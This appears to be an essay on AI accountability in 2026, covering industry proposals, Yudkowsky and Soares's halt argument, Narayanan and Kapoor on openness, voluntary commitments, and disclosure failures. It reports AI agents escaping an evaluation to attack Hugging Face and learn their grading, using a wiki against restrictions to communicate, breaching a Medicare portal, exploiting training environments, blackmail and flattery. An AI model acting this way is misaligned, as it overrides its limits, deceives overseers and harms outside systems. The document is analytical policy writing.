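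Still, Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In January 2026 he called it untenable to stop AI development, or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he wanted companies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He now also wants democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as those governments' compliance can be verified. But he still opposes a pause and wants to keep chips from China.

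Another weakness of the entente is that a country can have a lead and not use it for safety. In the hopeful scenario in Anthropic's paper, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. A coalition that was using its lead to proceed more cautiously would normally see it shrink.

The lead also belongs to the country, while individual companies decide when to release their models. An American developer that spent six extra months on safety might still be ahead of every Chinese developer, but it would lose customers to other American ones. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that a close race with China would push companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate, but a comfortable lead would not necessarily make companies careful. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes American companies as being in an outright race for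 market share and investors' money when they were already ahead of China.

Amodei proposes common rules for all AI companies in democratic countries, so that none loses by being careful. In January he admitted that American policymakers had largely rejected even his modest proposals because there was so much money to be made. The entente therefore doesn't avoid the critics' third premise, because it works only if democratic governments can make their own companies follow such rules, and a bigger lead over China doesn't help them do that.

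### A careful developer at the frontier

Amodei thinks that if a careful company stayed out of AI development, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, so staying out would achieve little. A careful company at the frontier can at least show that safe practices are compatible with making money and put pressure on other companies to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top".

When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety techniques, which other developers can use, and its analyses of risk, which the public can use to judge the company. All of this relies on the market, peers and reputation,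 and doesn't require a court or regulator. The evidence that it works is mostly Amodei's own experience, though, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

It probably works best for inexpensive practices that recruits and customers notice. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of serving users. Amodei worries that companies could save money by removing such filters, which no rule required when he wrote in January. He says no single company can solve this problem by voluntary action. He therefore accepts much of the critics' second premise, at least for expensive precautions.

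A company can also try to bind itself. Anthropic has a published safety framework that sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable, and an independent trust has a say in how the company is run. In September 2026 it promised to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. These evaluators come close to being what Bovens calls a forum, because they can question the company and pass judgement on it. But until a law gives their findings some force, the main consequence of a bad report is embarrassment, and the company can end the arrangement. We have to judge whether companies keep such promises from their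 record.

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. Leading gives a company more influence over its rivals, but it also speeds up the whole field. It is hard to argue that a company influential enough to change how its rivals behave would not also make them hurry.

The field's history also gives some reason for doubt. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit in 2015 because they thought a nonprofit could be trusted with powerful AI more than a commercial company such as Google, which then led the field. In 2024 Jan Leike, a departing leader of OpenAI's safety work, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By then a group of former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic. Twice, people who distrusted the leading developer started another one, and each time the race gained a strong competitor.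 Tegmark describes a whole camp in AI safety whose members call superintelligence inevitable and conclude that their own group had better build it.

### When the responsible party names itself

Karpf grants that Amodei's worries may be genuine, but points out that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race he proposes to slow. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. The Decoder reports a harsher charge from other critics, that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition.

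Anthropic has a decent reply to that charge. The transparency laws it supported in California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and its big rivals rather than start-ups. Some of its other proposals do serve its interests. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its product, and a limit on the whole industry's pace would favor whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei himself says developers needn't lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. His proposals may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want someone other than Anthropic to judge whether Anthropic is being responsible.

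Amodei says much the same. He lists AI companies among the threats, though he finds this awkward as a chief executive, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance can oversee them adequately. According to Fortune (2026), he is also deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has become concentrated in the industry. Quartz interpreted his January essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If that includes Anthropic, a careful company at the frontier can supplement public control but can't replace it.

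OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, offers competition as another reason to trust companies, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Sam Altman had already warned about a few powerful companies dominating AI, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that people believe the remark was aimed at Amodei. Competition is a check on a company that wants to dominate, because its customers can leave and, if it turns its AI against the public, others have systems of similar strength to defend with.

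But competition does much less to prevent accidents, and may well cause some. A company that delays a launch to investigate a strange test result gives its rivals time to catch up. A single dominant developer would feel less of that pressure, but nobody could easily challenge it. People who most fear permanent domination will want many developers, while those who most fear loss of control will want few, or the same rules for all of them.

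### Rules from people who know the technology

Many in the industry would like those rules to leave a large role to private experts. Amodei's reason is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated technology, and that even Anthropic struggled to write sensible rules for itself. He says a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the compliance work to things that matter very little while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own framework when this happens, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

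For that reason he at first supported only laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under these rules, outside experts would test the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. In November he added embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself to his list of principles for legislation.

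The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, developed the private version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government decides what level of risk is acceptable, every developer has to hire a licensed private regulator, and the regulators compete to find the best way to meet the government's target. These regulators can pay for scarce technical talent and change their methods faster than a ministry can.

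Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. The government can withdraw the licence of a regulator that is too lenient, but to recognise one it still needs some of the expertise it hoped to get from private regulators, though perhaps less than it would need to test every model itself.

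### Altman and Brockman's limits

In the November piece, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits as well as competition. They want frontier developers to agree on how intelligent AI can become relative to people, and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

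Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues exactly the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This counts against any plan that relies only on having the right developer in front. A conscientious company could solve alignment, beat every rival and still end up with a system nobody could correct. The limit would therefore have to apply to responsible developers too, and to Chinese ones. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, had already called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents, with the United States taking the lead.

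In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because neither principle sets a level or names anyone who could refuse permission, and limits that loosen as confidence grows depend heavily on whose confidence counts. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. Perplexity would at least give outsiders a number to check, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do after further training.

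The demand for proof of safeguards is more promising. It would work much like a licence if a regulator judged the proof and could block the next step, but it is a voluntary commitment if the developers judge the proof themselves. Developers may not be free to make that commitment together, since competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

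## The case that the controller's accountability is not what decides

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think it hardly matters who builds the most powerful AI, whereas the critics and the people who want democracies to stay ahead both assume that it does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an immediate halt to work on superintelligence because they expect any builder, however responsible, to lose control of it. Others think the mistake is to let only a few controllers have powerful AI, or that controllers fear their own machines enough to be careful without being forced to.

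### Why a good builder might fail too

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the system will try to do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares think training leaves a model with drives that only partly overlap with what its makers wanted. While the model is weak, the mismatch causes odd behaviour that the developer can notice and correct. A system that could outthink everyone might resist correction, and if it succeeded, nobody would get a second attempt. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

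The argument doesn't rule out safe superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the book's thesis, which covers "anything remotely like current techniques". MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same prediction for anything like the field's present methods and understanding.

The consequence for accountability is easiest to see as a multiplication:

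chance of disaster = chance that someone builds it × chance that the builder loses control

Accountability could lower either the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI or the chance that it causes disaster once built. Suppose the chance of disaster is 98%, and strict auditing brings it down to 95%. The audits would hardly be worth having. A regulator could reduce the risk much more by refusing permission to build it. So if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, accountability helps only if it leads to a halt that covers everyone.

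*An International Agreement* also considers how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, as some other experts estimate. The answer, like the value of a lead over rivals, depends on how much of the danger can be removed by being careful. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with the critics more about this than about the size of the danger.

A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would manage to overthrow humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Accountability matters most in that earlier period, since weaker systems may cause visible trouble while there is still time to react.

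Accountability lets the public stop an AI project only if the public is worried enough to want that. The obvious reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that accountable bodies are more likely to call a halt, because the people who bear the risk without sharing the profits can demand one through elections, courts and legislatures. But an elected government also answers to voters who want cures and jobs and fear falling behind. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A dictator who became afraid of the technology could stop his country's developers with a single order.

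On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that any leader who understood the danger would join a treaty to save his own life. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. They also want monitoring and enforcement, with military force as a last resort, and cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is weak, because it's hard to imagine anyone bombing data centres in the United States or China without starting a much larger war. A ban on superintelligence also couldn't allow a single exception, and nine countries have nuclear weapons after eighty years of efforts to limit them.

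A treaty like this would also reintroduce accountability, since governments would have to answer to inspectors. Although Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on AI's builder being well governed, they still need some way for states to hold one another accountable.

### Against a few trusted hands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, fear policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI more than they fear superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes such policies, which they call nonproliferation. Examples include chip export controls, licences for training models and bans on publishing a model's weights. Amodei's coalition would depend on some of these policies.

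They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can stop a very capable system from acquiring dangerous power. They suggest ordinary engineering methods: giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible, and installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it exceeds a safety limit. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they think a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail long before anyone let it run a factory.

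They argue that limiting AI to a few controllers would cause several problems. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, so governments would need increasingly intrusive measures to enforce the limits as training became cheaper. If thousands of products relied on one model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. In a set of slides, Narayanan adds that such limits make shocks more sudden. If the weights of a closely guarded model leaked, for example, nobody outside would have prepared for it.

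Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm when something goes wrong. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they would rely mainly on email filters and security training rather than on the model. Against biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment. They also recommend early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a strong free press, and expect these to help however AI develops.

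Part of their programme could backfire. They favour competition and open releases of models, and admit that both would make a superintelligence harder to control if one came. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That's reasonable under uncertainty, but nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object much less to accountability than to concentrated control. They list industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. They think safety helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo was cautious and led the field, while Cruise had a worse safety record and fell behind after losing its licence, though this still required a regulator to take the licence away. They concede that social media turned out worse, because it's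 hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators acted slowly. They are best understood as wanting many smaller controllers, each of which somebody can hold to account.

### Openness and technology that favours defence

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by Narayanan, the philosopher Seth Lazar and fast.ai's Jeremy Howard, accuses industry leaders of proposing rules against rogue AI that would cement their own power. It warns against trusting people as firefighters when they also want to profit from bringing the fire. Howard developed the point that year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, arguing that licensing powerful models would leave them with a few companies and governments that would then be very hard to restrain, and that open models let many more people study the technology and build defences.

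Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more worried about superintelligence than Howard is but distrusts central control for similar reasons. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he reported nine informal online polls in which he asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it. The majority preferred the delay in every poll. He proposed that developers focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, better air filtering and more secure software. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority. Although he is a leading advocate of decentralisation, in a January 2025 follow-up he also considered a very centralised emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

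The main objection to openness is that it also gives AI to people who answer to nobody. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights becomes a controller, able to remove the safety training and use the model in private. Courts and regulators can't question someone they can't identify. Each of these new controllers has little power compared with a government or a big company, so the danger depends on how much harm one person can do with a good model.

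The harm from AI cyberattacks depends a lot on whether defenders or attackers use a model first. Suppose a program has 200 serious flaws and a model can find 180 of them. If the defenders run the model first and fix everything it finds, an attacker with the same model will get almost nothing from it. If the attacker runs it first, or the defenders never run it, he has 180 ways in. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks defenders can find and fix flaws first because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that attackers already have open models only a few months behind the best, so restrictions mostly hold back the defenders. His argument works better for a software company than for a school or a small hospital, which may have nobody to run the model or install the repairs.

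Releasing model weights openly may not disperse power as much as supporters hope, either. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's free models with the earlier expansion of its telecoms company Huawei. The developer gives away the weights, sells services around them and ends up with customers who depend on it.

### What the advocates of openness say now

The capability gains of 2026 put this argument under strain. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, Thompson (2026) considered whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs, but thought the dangers justified extraordinary government powers over what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They conceded that restricting the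 best models might help briefly, but thought it would gain a few months at most, which governments should use to build resilience.

They also admitted that governments had mostly neglected resilience. Building resilience requires legislators and many agencies to pass laws, find money and work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such unilateral action partly because it bypasses the procedures that make restrictions on liberty answerable to the public. Critics of corporate power should take this objection seriously, since a government that frees itself from oversight in order to control AI companies becomes another unaccountable controller. But resilience is a weak alternative while governments keep failing to build it.

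Open models then caught up quickly. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. By early autumn, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers it to have crossed the same threshold. Lambert, who has long defended open models, wrote at first that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had been public in April. Then "Black October" brought a rush of critical security flaws in widely used software. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

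Lambert largely stands by his view, though he says he's nervous about it and that "fine" may understate the turbulence. An attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack, for example by luring people to the website. Public infrastructure was still running at the end of October, which is good evidence that openly releasing such a model doesn't cause immediate collapse. It's much weaker evidence about the next generation of models, or about biological weapons, where nobody can distribute a fix overnight.

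Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position more substantially in September, in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

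That last concession matters most here because their original case relied on controllers having good enough reasons to keep their systems under control, with regulation filling the gaps, and a leading developer had left a very large gap. They still believe society will get warnings before a catastrophe, and they point out that these agents misbehaved conspicuously while far from able to do serious harm.

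### Whether fear is enough

The hope that self-interest will make rulers and owners careful applies mainly to loss of control over AI, because they would suffer that harm along with everyone else. The argument is that the heads of AI companies have families and wouldn't build something they expected to kill them, and that a dictator who has spent his life avoiding coups wouldn't hand his country to a machine that might overthrow him.

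Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. According to Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), they did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. No outside body had to compel them to check, since they would have died too. But the talk attributes their confidence to physicists understanding the relevant laws fairly well.

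In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no significant part. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers made this error even though they had every reason to get the number right. AI developers have no theory comparable to the physicists', so fear of disaster is likely to be a poorer guide for them.

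Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree with the argument from self-interest, since their treaty depends on it, but they don't think today's leaders believe in the danger. They admit that a leader who imagined a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try.

Competition increases the danger. Suppose a leader would accept a 5% chance of death in return for being first, and thinks a certain system has a 20% chance of killing everyone. With no rivals, he refuses to build it. Now suppose a rival is 90% likely to build the same system if he doesn't. Refusing still leaves him with an 18% chance of dying. Going ahead adds only two percentage points, so he builds it. If he were certain that the rival would go ahead, refusing wouldn't reduce his risk at all, however dangerous the system was. Each leader can reason this way, so they may all build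 something that none of them would have built without rivals. Self-interest would then favour an agreement not to build it, as long as each could check that the others were complying.

The people building AI have behaved rather like this. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, reports that several Anthropic employees said in September that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Their work continued even so. Newport thinks AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence, but the employees evidently disagree. Sinha reports that one researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

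These warnings reached the public, but that can't be counted on, even in a democracy. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, threatening them with the loss of shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An owner who silences warnings to protect the company's reputation may also miss the one that would have saved him. A free flow of information isn't enough either, since people at Anthropic heard the warnings in 2026 and carried on.

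Fear has had some effect. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, report that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk now back calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, and Chinese official publications have also warned about losing control. According to Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would make independent verification compulsory. If a company's own fear were enough, Congress wouldn't need to compel it. OpenAI most likely supports the bill because it wants its competitors to be careful too, as one would expect from the incentives of the race.

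### What each view predicts

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, good governance should make little difference to what the most capable models try to do, and bad behaviour should get harder to remove as models improve. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* lists the evidence they cite, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, antisemitic outbursts from Grok and flattery from ChatGPT. These models come from three companies with different reputations for safety, which fits the theory. But the essay denies that any of the evidence supports the theory, and ordinary engineering mistakes would also occur at every company. A fairer test is whether faults that developers have fixed stay fixed in more capable models.

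Many AI safety researchers treat the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment, which would seem to support Yudkowsky and Soares, but security specialists mostly blame negligence. Singh complains that calling the agents "rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it created, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident supports the critics, since a properly supervised company would probably have used those methods. An incident in which agents got out even though the developer had taken every known precaution would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

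If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, harm should grow in steps small enough for people to notice and respond to. Attacks using open models should increase and then level off as defenders adapt. They also made two testable predictions in 2025: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A huge disaster with no smaller ones before it, or an attack using an open model that killed a great many people, would count heavily against their view. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen, and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute.

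If fear of losing control of AI is enough to make controllers careful, they should take expensive precautions against it even where no law requires them to, and dictatorships should do so about as well as democracies. The same controllers should do much less about surveillance and other harms that fall only on other people. The critics expect outside pressure to matter in both cases, and the timing of one precaution favours them. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's.

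## Whether AI companies can be made to answer for risk

The critics' third premise is that nobody can compel global corporations or totalitarian states. This is easier to check for corporations, because most leading AI companies operate in countries with courts, newspapers and elected legislatures. The companies' record in 2026 was mixed by Bovens's definition of accountability. They explained a good deal, though often late, and let a few outsiders question them. Hardly anyone outside the companies could punish them, although by December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills that would change this.

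### Promises that nobody monitored

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Nine more companies signed over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They gave a company a point for each part of a commitment that its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had kept.

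The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on the three questions about protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero could still have had good security, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights, and some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. But outsiders can't tell whether it did. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them.

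The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Max Tegmark, asks experts to grade companies instead. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, eight reviewers graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Letter grades involve more judgement than yes-or-no questions, and the institute openly wants stricter rules. But its reviewers could mark a company down for a weak plan.

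OpenAI's 83% score measured whether the company had published evidence of practices such as safety testing. In 2026, OpenAI staff weren't watching the tests closely enough, a failure the score couldn't measure.

### What OpenAI knew, and when it told anyone

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on August 26, 2026, shows that the company missed earlier warnings. An internal team had noticed agents going on the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes another missed chance on July 5, when an outage led OpenAI to open a security incident. The agents attacked Hugging Face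 on July 11, and OpenAI took another week to work out what was happening.

Some 1,200 agents had been working together, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. Accountability is supposed to produce lessons like this, and no regulator had ordered OpenAI to publish it. But Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve its documents.

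The other main incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. On June 19 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

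OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of past runs, but OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10. Australia waited 83 days for the news, and OpenAI's security team had known for the last 29 of them. OpenAI emailed the agency at an address where the public reports security flaws. The Australian government was slow too. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for nine days.

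Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He complained to Sam Altman and described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations. The agents may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

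OpenAI deserves some credit for searching an enormous number of old runs and reporting an embarrassing break-in to the victim. A company that wanted to hide the breach could have chosen not to look. It is worrying, though, that Australia only learned of an attack on its own health system because a foreign company decided to search its records. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

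### Warnings from the staff

Months before the attacks, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives ignored the warning and told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff members were concerned about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

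People who compare democracies with dictatorships usually worry that leaders won't hear bad news. In this case the executives heard it, but they had a launch date to meet. This fits the critics' second premise well, because the executives didn't correct an error that was costly to correct and that nobody could force them to correct.

In early October the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third was Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026)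 gives Korbak's and Wang's accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, although it had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its specific reasons. The three wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, which could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to the outsiders best able to understand it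 may have less protection than one who takes it to a government office.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did make some expensive changes. In August it paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During that pause it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried that it might do things nobody had authorised.

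OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

OpenAI has also started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to proceed with. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. The operator of a nuclear plant has to persuade a regulator that can keep the plant shut, whereas OpenAI itself decides whether its safety cases are good enough.

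No law required OpenAI to stop training, so the pauses are evidence, though weak, against a strong version of premise 2, on which companies never correct a costly error unless someone compels them. The August pause came after the Hugging Face attack had become public, and the September one after OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had got into government websites. Bovens would count the bad publicity as a consequence, so informal accountability arguably worked, but after the damage. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

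### Outsiders who were allowed to ask

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. Jackson and Ford report that the three had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million entries on a message board that the agents had used. That is more than 55,000 entries per person per day. They couldn't read them all, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity they were investigating.

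OpenAI also limited what they could examine. They had no access to the unreleased model that had run 95% of the agents, and they could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the first warning in May, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 and, by one week, the Medicare breach. The limits may have had innocent reasons, given how much material there was and how little time. But a forum is weak if it can ask only the questions its subject permits, even when, as here, the people asking are among the most respected in their field.

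METR had better access at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI assistance with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

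The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since rivals could use an explanation of how a company doubled its rate of progress, but the redaction is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. METR can read evidence in confidence but can't act on it. A government inspector could read everything in confidence and then act on it, much as bank supervisors do with information that would cause a panic if they published it.

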